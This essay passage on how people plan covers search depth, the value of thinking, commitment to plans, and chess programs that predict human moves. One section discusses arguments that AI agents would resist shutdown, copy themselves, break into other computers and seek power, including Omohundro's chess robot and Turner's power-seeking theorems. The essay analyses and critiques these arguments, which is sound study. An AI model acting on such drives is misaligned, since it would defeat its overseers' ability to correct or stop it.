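The r terms are the rewards that the planner foresees at each step, γ is the discount factor, and Q<sub>habit</sub> is how well action a′ has turned out before in s′, the situation where the planner stops looking ahead. With k = 0 the formula describes pure habit, and with a large enough k it describes full planning.

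The experiment had three stages. At each of the first two, the player chose between two pictures, and each choice led to one place 70 per cent of the time and to another 30 per cent. One of the four final places held a reward, which moved every few rounds. Suppose a player's first choice leads to its usual second place, and the second choice then leads to its less likely final place, where the reward is. A player who plans all the way to the end should pick the other first picture next time, because it offers a better route to that final place. A player who looks one step ahead and then relies on habit should repeat the first choice, because the second place now seems good.

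Players combined planning with habit. Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. The hurried group relied more on habit after looking one step ahead, so time pressure seems to shorten planning without ending it. With so few people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

In another experiment described by Kuperwajs and colleagues, participants traced the most rewarding path through a lattice of discs that scrolled down a touchscreen. They also reduced their planning depth first, preferring to look less far ahead, or to update their plans less often, rather than judge each step less precisely.

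### How deep people search

These tasks are so short that nobody could look more than a few steps ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game that lets players look further ahead. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions.

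Their model of a player combines most of the mechanisms above. It quickly estimates a position's value by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a free space. It then examines the most promising moves first and prunes those that look poor. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as a distracted person would. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play the model found. For most people this was between four and six moves, counting both players' moves.

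These figures probably overstate how far ahead people consciously plan. Players report looking less far ahead, and earlier studies also found lower numbers. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that errors in the model's value estimates add up along a line of play, so only the first few moves amount to a definite plan. The model also often keeps searching after its choice has settled.

The differences between people are more informative than the absolute numbers. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their estimated search depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper search and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players' value estimates did not improve. Among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones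 and started from a lower level, both search depth and value estimates improved with practice.

Psychologists have long disputed how much chess experts rely on search. In 1946 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, though the stronger ones were better at reconstructing positions from memory. Many psychologists concluded that experts mainly recognise patterns. But Kuperwajs and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure, or having to count backwards while playing, hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts do rely on search. In four-in-a-row, attention to patterns and deeper search both mattered.

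In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. Players searched deeper when they had more time but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

Beginners may search very little. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) compares a simple "Intuitive Gamer" model with an expert model based on the four-in-a-row research, which searches about five moves deep. People seem to simulate an unfamiliar game quickly and shallowly. Depth also depends on the problem, so "four to six moves" should not be treated as a fixed human limit. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) had people draw a path on their phones that collected every gem on a grid without crossing itself. In some problems, going to the nearest gem each time was enough. In others, that led to a dead end, and players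 had to plan up to eight gems ahead.

People may not look ahead at all when nothing prompts them to. Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues showed this in 2002 with a bargaining game. One player proposes how to divide $5. If the other refuses, they swap roles and bargain over $2.50, and after a second refusal they swap again and bargain over $1.25. Two selfish players can solve the game by working backwards. In the last round the first player could keep almost all of the $1.25, so in the second round the other player would have to offer $1.25 of the $2.50, keeping $1.25. An offer of about $1.25 should therefore be enough in the first round.

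The typical offer was a little over 2 dollars. The researchers had hidden the three sums behind boxes on a screen, and many players made their first offer without opening the boxes for the later rounds, so they cannot have worked backwards from those sums. Fairness or fear of a refusal could also explain the size of the offers. After the researchers taught people to reason backwards, offers fell close to 1.25 dollars, so the players were capable of it but had not thought to do it.

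### When more thinking is worth it

Thinking further is worthwhile only if it might change the decision. For a single act of thinking c, such as imagining one more consequence, the value of computation is

VOC(c) = E[max<sub>p</sub> V(p | after c)] − max<sub>p</sub> V(p | now) − λ

Here V(p) is the expected value of plan p, E is the average over what the thinking might reveal, and λ is the cost of the effort. Suppose one plan is worth 5 points and another has an unknown value of −10, −5, 5 or 10, all equally likely. A planner who finds out the second plan's value and then picks the better plan gets 5 points three times in four and 10 points one time in four, or 6.25 on average. That is 1.25 more than taking the first plan without checking, so finding out is worthwhile if λ is 1 point but not if it is 1.5. If the first plan were worth 10, the planner would gain nothing by finding out.

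The formula accounts only for the next thought, but sometimes one thought is useless while two are useful. Suppose the known plan is worth 10, the alternative consists of two unknown amounts of the same kind, and each discovery subtracts 0.5 from the result. Discovering one amount can't raise the alternative's expected value above 10. But looking at one amount and then, if it is positive, at the other is worthwhile on average, because the expected gain is 1.25 and the expected deduction is 0.75. Deciding what to think about is therefore itself a planning problem.

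Psychologists have studied how people plan by making them click for each piece of information. In one experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web, picking up three rewards on the way, each worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. The rewards were hidden until the player clicked on them, and every click caused a three-second delay. On average, people earned only 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have.

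Participants used 81.5 per cent of their clicks to explore whichever path looked best so far. They tended to stop when that path was good in itself, as Simon's satisficer would, but its lead over the next-best path had more effect on when they stopped. The lead matters even more in the optimal strategy.

The researchers then changed where the large rewards and losses could be. People checked the starts of several paths when the large amounts were there, but followed one path all the way down, past small losses, when the large amounts were at the far end. In a version where players could click anywhere, many began at the far end if the large amounts were there, which is a kind of backward planning.

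People tended to search forwards. When the large amounts could be anywhere, 92.4 per cent of their clicks were on places they could reach directly from the start or from a place already uncovered, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal strategy. This barely hurt their performance. Players who acted as travel agents and looked up hotel prices for a road trip had the same bias, but searched in other orders more often when that was more useful.

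Memory may explain the contrast with Huys and colleagues' volunteers, who kept pruning even when it hurt their results. They had to keep each sequence and its running total in their heads, whereas the click experiments leave the numbers on the screen. If memory is the reason, the click experiments measure how well people direct their search when they don't have to remember it, and everyday planning is probably worse.

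Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a similar result from 12.5 million online chess games. Players spent longer on positions where a chess program's deep search improved most on its shallow search, and the effect was larger among stronger players. People seem to have some sense in advance of when thinking will help.

### Whether "resource-rational" explains anything

Critics object that a resource-rational model, which assumes people make good use of limited mental operations, can fit any behaviour, because whatever a person does is optimal for someone with the right mental costs. If researchers can explain every departure from the optimum by adding a new cost, no result can prove the theory wrong. The click experiments raise this worry because they estimated the cost of a click separately for each person. When people searched forwards more than the model had predicted, the researchers improved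 the fit by adding a bias towards forward search. Ho and colleagues likewise improved their model's fit to behaviour in mazes by allowing for a tendency to stay near the edge.

But adjusting the cost per click can't make the model fit every way of searching. For example, no cost makes it optimal to start at the far end of a path when all the large rewards are at the beginning. The model's predictions about how people would change their search could therefore have failed. The model also described people better than combinations of simpler rules in seven of the eight settings tested, even though it had one main adjustable parameter and some of those combinations had up to nine.

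Pruning after losses is harder to justify as resource-rational. One defence is that a fixed rule takes little effort and usually works outside the laboratory, where large gains seldom come soon after large losses. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence of how often such gains occur. Without that evidence, calling the reflex resource-rational does not explain why people prune.

Even a successful model of this kind doesn't explain how people come to search as they do. The spider's web has only 17 places, but the problem of choosing which to uncover has more than four billion states, too many for anyone to work through in their head. The one-step formula would be easy enough to use, but it described most of the players poorly. People have presumably learned or inherited good ways of searching. Like bounded optimality, resource-rationality is best read as a claim about how good the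 result is, not how it came about. It is most useful for predicting how search will change when the payoffs change, provided that someone has already measured the costs of searching.

### Keeping to a plan

After people stop deliberating about what to do, they usually treat the matter as settled. The philosopher Michael Bratman made this central to his account of planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On older views, an intention was roughly a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it. Bratman argued that an intention is also a commitment, which affects later reasoning.

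The commitments in a plan are partial. A tenant who decides on Monday to collect money from a sister on Thursday still has to decide how to get there, but can do so later, when they know more about the buses. The plan also rules out some options. If a friend suggests going away on Thursday, the tenant can refuse because the trip conflicts with the plan, without comparing it with everything else they could do that day. An earlier decision therefore reduces the search breadth of later ones.

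Bratman also held that plans should be stable. The tenant could reconsider the loan every hour but doesn't, because that would take time and the sister has arranged her day around the visit. Some news should still reopen the question, and in 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design for artificial agents that allows for this. A filter rejects options that conflict with current plans, and an override lets through those that seem important enough. A friend's call offering 600 dollars as a gift should get past the filter.

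A person who keeps to a plan will sometimes pass up something better. Bratman accepted this, but thought that a habit of rarely reconsidering can still be reasonable because the alternative is to deliberate constantly. How often to reconsider depends on how fast the world changes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with simulated agents that collected points on a changing grid. Agents that finished each plan before thinking again did better when the grid changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered often did better when it changed fast.

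Bratman's theory is partly about how people ought to reason, and the experiments above provide little evidence on whether people actually reason that way, because most of the tasks last less than a minute. In a follow-up to the click experiments, players could go back to uncovering rewards after they had begun to move, but did so in only 3.9 per cent of rounds. However, nothing in the web changed while they moved, so they had little reason to think again. The theory's main support is everyday observation. People make appointments and keep them, and shared projects would be very hard to organise if they didn't.

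### Planning or imitation?

A stronger claim is that most apparent long-range planning is really habit, picked up from other people, that only looks as if someone had worked it out from a goal. A student near the end of school may compare colleges because everyone in the class is doing it, even though this looks like a search for the best means to a good career. Someone who founds a company may have learned to act as founders do, working long hours and asking people for help, and may enjoy the approval that comes with it.

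One argument for this view is that simple trial and error would struggle to teach someone to order a cake a week ahead, because the reward comes so long after the action. People can learn to do it by copying others instead. Over many generations, people have copied successful behaviour more than unsuccessful behaviour, so customs that serve some purpose have spread. A person who follows such a custom can act effectively towards a distant goal without ever having pictured it.

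The argument about delay is weaker than it looks, because people can plan an action without having been rewarded for it before. Someone who has heard that the bakery needs a week's notice, and who wants a cake for Saturday, can work out when to order. This is means-end reasoning because the person combines a fact with their own goal, even if, as a supporter of the view will reply, they learned the fact from other people. The disagreement is therefore about how often people make new combinations of facts and goals rather than repeat ones they have seen.

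The experiments show that people can make new plans. Nobody could have copied a route through Ho and colleagues' mazes, because the mazes changed every time, and players in the click experiments changed their search when the rewards moved. But these plans cover a few moves and take seconds or minutes, whereas the claim is about plans over months and years. The evidence for and against the claim over those periods is mostly introspection and anecdote, and people are often wrong about why they did something.

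A change in the facts would be a better test here too, as it was for the tenant's habit of ringing the sister. If a college triples its fees, a student who is following custom will still apply unless friends start to act differently. Most people probably follow custom in part and work things out in part. The view that people follow custom is most convincing about where goals and options come from. Zhang and colleagues' players also tended to think of what had worked before, and much of what people have seen work is what others do. The view is less convincing about what people do once they have those goals and options. The tenant may have learned from other people that families lend money, but still had to work out that this sister would probably agree and that the money would arrive before Friday.

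## What can be predicted from a goal alone

If an agent always takes the best action open to it, a predictor needs to know only the agent's goal and situation. The predictor can work out the best action from these and forecast it, without simulating the agent's thinking.

Economists often forecast how a firm will respond to a tax by assuming that it maximizes profit. Suppose a product costs 20 dollars to make, and a firm that charges p dollars sells 100 − p units. Its profit is (p − 20) × (100 − p), which is highest at a price of 60 dollars. A tax of 10 dollars a unit raises the cost to 30 dollars and the most profitable price to 65. The economist can forecast this 5-dollar increase without knowing how the firm sets its prices.

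### Friedman's billiard player

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, the economist Milton Friedman (1953) argued that such forecasts can be accurate even if nobody at the firm does the calculation. He compared firms to expert billiard players, who shoot as if they could judge every angle exactly and instantly solve the equations of motion. They can't, but they would not be experts unless they got much the same results in some other way. His argument about firms relied partly on competition, because managers may set prices by habit or chance, but firms that happen to come close to the most profitable price will grow, and the others will tend to lose money.

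Friedman judged a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. He added that a theory must specify the circumstances in which it works. The formula for objects falling in a vacuum accurately predicts the fall of a compact ball dropped a moderate distance, but not that of a feather. Someone who treats people as optimal planners therefore has to find out whether that assumption predicts well for a given person facing a given problem.

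A critic in the online magazine Evonomics called the billiard argument circular and said we learn nothing about billiard players from it. This criticism is fair if the forecast is only that experts will make their shots, since that is why we call them experts, but less fair if the equations are used to forecast the angle at which a player will strike the ball, because that forecast could be wrong.

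Competition may also be too weak to do what Friedman needed, because an agent can get nearly the best result from an action that isn't close to the best one. Suppose a second firm sets its price by adding 40 dollars to its cost per unit. Before the tax it charges 60 dollars, as an optimal planner would. After the tax it charges 70, a rise twice as large as forecast. Its profit is 1,200 dollars, only 2 per cent below the maximum of 1,225. Competitors are unlikely to drive it out of business over that difference, and its managers may never notice it.

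### When an agent's limits show

Simon accepted part of Friedman's case. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) distinguishes an agent's outer environment (the surroundings it acts in) from its inner environment (how it is built and organised). If an agent is well adapted, we can often predict what it will do from its goal and outer environment alone. For example, someone who sees a snowy landscape can guess that many of the animals there are white without knowing much about their biology.

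But an agent's limits show in its behaviour when a task strains it. A bridge serves as a level surface under ordinary traffic, and the properties of its materials become apparent only when it is overloaded. An electric motor reverses on command until a job requires faster reversals than it can manage. Its behaviour then depends on how it is built as well as on the job.

Simon's best-known example, in the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, is an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is complicated mainly because the beach is. But the ant can't see far, so it deals with each obstacle as it reaches it and can easily end up taking long detours. A predictor that computed the shortest way home would predict the ant's general direction but not its detours.

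In the bargaining experiment by Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, working backwards from the players' goal predicted their behaviour well only after the researchers had taught them to reason that way. The goal and the rules were the same throughout, so a predictor also needed to know whether the players would look ahead.

The shortcut should work best when people have had practice and quick feedback and have few options. A billiard player has made thousands of similar shots, sees each result within seconds, and chooses little more than a direction and a speed. The player can come close to the best shot by trial and error, and has few options to overlook. The tenant may never have been short of rent before, and has more possible actions than anyone could list. Career choices are even harder to predict this way, because people make them only a few times and may wait decades for the result.

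According to Mirrokni and colleagues, a rational agent makes the best choice however it searches, but a bounded agent's choice can depend strongly on how it searches. They also mention a shopper who spends a fixed share of the budget on each good, whatever the prices. This shopper behaves exactly like an optimal planner with a suitable goal. Very many habits will look optimal if the predictor can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, so a fair test has to fix the goal beforehand.

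### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

The shortcut also works only if the predictor can compute the best action, which is impossible in a game like chess. Even so, a weak player who can't predict a much stronger opponent's moves can be confident that the opponent will win. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge wanted to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, an editor told him that no one could write that story.

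The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. But the weaker player still knows that Deep Blue chooses moves that lead towards a win.

Suppose the weaker player gives each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance of being Deep Blue's next move, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the player had underrated, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

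Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the more powerful we believe a chess program to be, the more confident we are that it will win and the less sure we are of its next move. This doesn't hold in very simple games like noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn perfect play and a stronger player therefore has no surprising moves to make.

Forecasting an outcome is therefore a different task from forecasting an action. If an optimal planner needs 600 dollars by Friday, it is safer to predict that the planner will have the money than to predict how. For the tenant, the action may be easier to predict than the outcome. A friend who knows the family could guess that the tenant will ring the sister, but be much less sure that the tenant will pay the rent on time.

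### Why many goals might share the same means

Some forecasts concern the means an agent will use to reach its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could tell that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for.

The best-known forecast of this kind is that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued this in *The basic AI drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent being switched off, because it could then no longer play. It also has a reason to break into other computers, copy itself and take resources, since these could help it play better. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents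 Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that an agent will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

Nick Bostrom's *The superintelligent will* (2012) generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis. Sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with nearly all of the final ones. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank, Bostrom held that the need for self-preservation depends heavily on the final goal, while an agent has a more general reason to keep its goal from changing.

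Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program cannot use means outside the game, because its designers defined its goal relative to a search space of chess positions and the goal has no meaning outside that space. This is correct for ordinary chess programs such as AlphaZero, whose search cannot include guarding a power cable or distracting an opponent. But Omohundro's robot has a world model that includes its own off switch. The objection therefore limits Omohundro's argument to agents that can represent such means and act on them.

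### Counting the outcomes within reach

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the argument mathematically by asking how many possible goals make a given action optimal. A goal here is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of a Markov decision process. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up at a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

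| Value of ghost, cherry, apple | Optimal planner ends at | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | ghost | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | ghost | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | cherry | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | apple | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | cherry | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | apple | 100% |

The optimal planner survives in four of the six cases. Whenever death is the best ending, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best, so survival is best under at least twice as many orders as death is. If going right gave access to 500 times as many endings as going left, going right would be best under at least 500 times as many orders.

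Turner and colleagues' theorem applies the same idea to larger problems. Roughly, if one set of final situations contains a copy of another, with only the states relabelled, then ending up in the larger set is optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. The theorem assumes a planner that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. But a planner that counts only the next reward has no general reason to prefer an action that keeps more options open.

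The paper also defines the power that an agent has in state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward an optimal planner would collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible goals. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can go straight to either of two places and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers, and an agent with three such places has a power of 3/4.

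The action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action led to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first was optimal for only a third of random goals because it was a detour for most of them.

Neither paper shows that what holds for most possible goals also holds for the goals agents actually have. Designers try to specify good goals rather than picking them at random, and Turner and colleagues stress that they have not proved that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found a bias towards keeping those desires and leaving less to chance, but no general bias towards survival or gaining resources. One reply is that Gallow's models leave out the kind of action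 the thesis is about, such as gathering resources now to have better choices later.

### How much of this needs an optimal planner

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its goal leads it to the first set, some reshuffling of the values that goal assigns to outcomes would lead it to the second. They prove that many procedures meet this condition when the second set is larger in a specific sense. One is a satisficer that picks at random among all outcomes at or above a threshold. The last column of the table shows its chance of survival when the threshold is 3. That chance averages two-thirds over the six rows, the same as for the optimal planner.

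An agent that always chose the worst ending would also survive in four of the six cases, and one that picked at random would survive two-thirds of the time. A rule that chooses by value alone, regardless of what the endings are, must choose each of the three endings equally often over the six rows. The two-thirds therefore comes from the number of endings, not from how well the agent chooses among them.

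Ability matters because it determines which outcomes an agent can reach. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. They discuss DQN, a learning program from 2015 that never got out of the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the value of the treasures could not have sent it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later program that explored much better, can probably be redirected to many parts of the game. The forecast therefore requires an agent competent enough to reach many outcomes, but not an optimal planner.

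The result applies less clearly to people. The satisficer in the table is equally likely to pick any acceptable outcome, but the tenant takes the first acceptable means that comes to mind, and familiar ones come first. If the tenant has never thought of an option, making it more valuable won't make the tenant choose it. The proof for satisficers therefore doesn't cover a satisficer like the tenant.

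An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper shows that limited search can reverse a prediction based on optimal planning. Suppose an agent has an astronomically large number of possible actions. If it goes left, half of them lead to one final state and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal planner has more power on the right (3/4, compared with 2/3 on the left). But an agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the two rare ones. Going right then gives it only one final state and a power of 1/2, so it has more usable power on the left. Similarly, we would not say that people have the power to win the lottery just because some policy would have them buy the winning ticket.

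### What follows from "600 dollars by Friday"

If only the probability of having 600 dollars by Friday matters, the optimal planner will probably arrange more than one source of money. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the tenant's sister will lend the money and an 80 per cent chance that a shop will buy the guitar in time. If the two are independent, arranging both raises the chance of success to 98 per cent, and adding a third source with an even chance raises it to 99. The planner would keep adding sources as long as each made failure a little less likely, and would guard against anything that could interrupt the plan, such as a flat phone battery. The tenant stops once the sister agrees. The extra steps the planner would take are therefore mostly backups, many of which barely improve the chance of success.

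The planner behaves this way because its goal contains so little. If it also valued time and possessions, and considered missing the rent as bad as losing 1,000 dollars, it would accept at most 80 dollars' worth of trouble to arrange the guitar sale as a backup, and at most 10 dollars' worth to arrange the third source. It would drop many of the odder means, including most messages to distant acquaintances, but would still consider more options than the tenant did.

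The horizon also affects which resources are useful. If nothing after Friday counts, the planner has no use for a qualification that would raise its wages next year, or for a 601st dollar. If the goal is to pay the rent every month for life, savings and a better job become valuable. The resource-seeking argument is therefore more convincing for agents with distant or open-ended goals than for an agent with one small task and a deadline. Even the small task can justify more and more precautions if the agent ignores their drawbacks.

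### Planning to plan better

Another argument is that a bounded planner has a reason to keep improving, and so to approach the ideal, because better planning helps with almost any goal. Its world model is imperfect, it considers too few actions and it wastes some of its time, but it can notice these faults and plan to correct them. Omohundro had made a similar forecast about AI systems that can modify themselves. He expected them to try to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour.

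Supporters of the argument think it also explains the other shared means. An agent that can't reach its goal in one obvious step can put its future self in a better position to reach it. Staying in existence means a planner with the same goal will exist later, and gaining resources or information lets that planner make better plans. For example, someone walking through a building might look up from their phone so that a moment later they will know where the door handle is.

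Critics reply that a lookup table could contain an optimal policy. Such a table can't improve its planning, but an agent that followed it would still avoid shutdown whenever that served its goal. Supporters answer that they count anything that behaves like a planner as a planner. This answers the objection but makes the claim nearly true by definition, as they partly concede. It also weakens any inference about what happens inside the agent. Another objection is that better planning could equally be said to serve gaining resources, because it lets an agent use resources it couldn't use before. Both descriptions seem right, so there is little reason to treat planning as more basic than gaining resources.

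A planner that only ever improved its planning would never reach its goal. Supporters reply that it should act directly whenever an obvious step towards the goal is available. But then how much it improves its planning depends on the time and effort required. A tenant whose rent is due on Friday has good reason to spend ten minutes asking a friend for ideas, but no reason to take a course in decision theory.

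The argument makes it plausible that planners with time and distant goals will try to plan better, but it gives no reason to expect them to come close to optimal planning. The possibilities multiply at every step, so even a much faster planner can search only a little further ahead. A planner must also think of improving its planning before it can do so, and it may overlook that option as easily as any other.

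## Predicting people by simulating their limited search

A predictor that knows what someone wants still has to predict how they will try to get it. It could simulate a planner stronger than the person, simulate one with similar limits, or learn directly from records of what people did in similar situations. Chess is good for comparing these methods because nearly every player has the same goal, the rules fix the possible moves, ratings measure skill, and the website Lichess has records of more than a billion games.

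### Weakening a strong chess program

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues measured how often chess programs choose the move that a human player made. They took 10,000 games from each of nine rating levels between 1100 and 1900; the average Lichess player is rated about 1500. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

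Researchers first tested 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, each of which searched the tree of possible moves to a different depth. Chess websites often reduce the depth to give weaker players a fair game. The deepest version predicted human moves most accurately at almost every level of skill. This counts against the idea that people are optimal planners who simply stop early, because a shallow version should then predict weak players better than a deep one does. The versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. Limiting the depth probably fails because a shallow Stockfish still misses very little within the few moves it searches, whereas a weak player can overlook a threat that is one move away.

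Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself. The researchers tested copies from eight stages of its training, and the best matched up to 46 per cent of human moves. Each copy predicted the moves of weak and strong players about equally well, so stopping the training early didn't make Leela play like a human beginner either.

Maia, the researchers' own program, uses a similar network but is trained to predict human moves. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating level. Maia chooses the move to which its network gives the highest probability, without searching. Each version was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. At their best, the five versions for which the researchers gave exact figures predicted between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent of moves correctly. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than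 Leela did. No such program can predict every move, because players of equal skill often choose different moves in the same position.

Letting Maia search only ten simulated lines of play per move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Taken alone, that result suggests a model for predicting people's behaviour should not search at all.

### Maia's successors

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, and their forecasts varied erratically between skill levels. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would blunder, and still better players would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings into account. Its predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27 per cent of sampled positions, compared with 1 per cent for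 the original Maia. On its own test set, Maia-2 matched 53.3 per cent of players' moves on average, compared with 51.4 per cent for the best version of Maia, 44.5 per cent for Leela and 40.4 per cent for Stockfish.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Allie learned from 91 million games to predict the next move, how long the player would think about it and who would win. It can play with or without search. When it searches, it simulates more lines of play in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer.

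*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the latest of the Maia programs. The table compares the programs on the same 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Program | Search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | no | 55.7% |
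| Allie | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | no | 57.1% |

Maia-2 is at some disadvantage here because it learned from slower games. Across players of all levels, search improved Allie's accuracy by only 0.2 points, and Maia-3, which used no search, was even more accurate. A better network therefore helped much more than adding search.

Part of the improvement came from giving the network information about how the position arose. An optimal chess player has almost no use for this information, because the best move depends on the current position and a few details, such as whether castling is still allowed. But the original Maia became about 3 points more accurate when its input included the last six moves by each side. Monroe and colleagues also found a substantial gain from including the previous seven positions, and no significant further gain from including 31. They suggest that people form plans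 and reveal weaknesses as they play. This fits Bratman's view that people keep to plans they have begun, though earlier moves may also help by showing what kind of player is making them.

### Search held close to human play

Search lowered Maia's accuracy because it used settings that suit a program trying to win. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search can improve the forecasts if it stays close enough to what people usually play. Their method gives each move a probability π(a), chosen to make the following quantity as large as possible:

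Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) × Q(a) − λ × D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ)

Q(a) is the search's estimate of how good move a is, and τ(a) is the probability that a network trained on human games gives to that move. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the forecast departs from the network's:

D<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ τ) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two are the same. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from human habits. For fixed estimates Q, the solution is

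π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e<sup>Q(a)/λ</sup>

so a move gets a high probability if people often play it and the search finds nothing wrong with it. The researchers used this form of the penalty in the board game Diplomacy. In chess and Go they used AlphaZero's standard search, which makes nearly the same trade-off.

Suppose a player is choosing between three moves. The obvious capture loses a piece a few moves later, a quiet retreat is sound, and a strange-looking sacrifice is slightly better than the retreat. The last three columns show the forecast for different values of λ.

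| Move | Human network | Chance of winning, from search | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 60% | 40% | 56% | 22% | 0% |
| Retreat | 30% | 55% | 33% | 50% | 2% |
| Sacrifice | 10% | 60% | 11% | 28% | 98% |

With a large λ, the model still predicts that the player will fall for the capture, as a beginner might. With a very small λ, it predicts that the player will find the sacrifice, which most people would never consider. With the middle value, it favours the retreat, as we would expect from a strong player who sees the problem with the capture and then plays the next natural move.

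The results in chess and Go follow the same pattern. The next table shows the percentage of human moves the program matched when it simulated 50 lines of play per move.

| Players | No search | Best λ | Smallest λ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

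In chess, search improved predictions most for the strongest players, and the best λ for them was smaller. Both results make sense if stronger players calculate further and care more about small advantages. Search helped even more when each Maia network was used to predict players stronger than those it was trained on, so adding search seems to resemble how players improve. In Diplomacy, where seven players move at the same time, the same method made the program much stronger but did not clearly improve its predictions of human moves.

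The percentage of moves matched can also understate how much search matters. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues collected 7,483 online games in which people played against several versions of Allie or against Maia. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed like a 2136-rated player without search and like a 2528-rated player with it, even though search had barely changed its overall accuracy. A small number of critical moves can decide a game. Allie also did better when it searched longer in positions where people would think longer. When it searched equally on every move, with the same average effort, it performed like a 2318-rated player. Simulating search is therefore more useful for forecasting the result of a game than for forecasting the next move.

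### The strongest players

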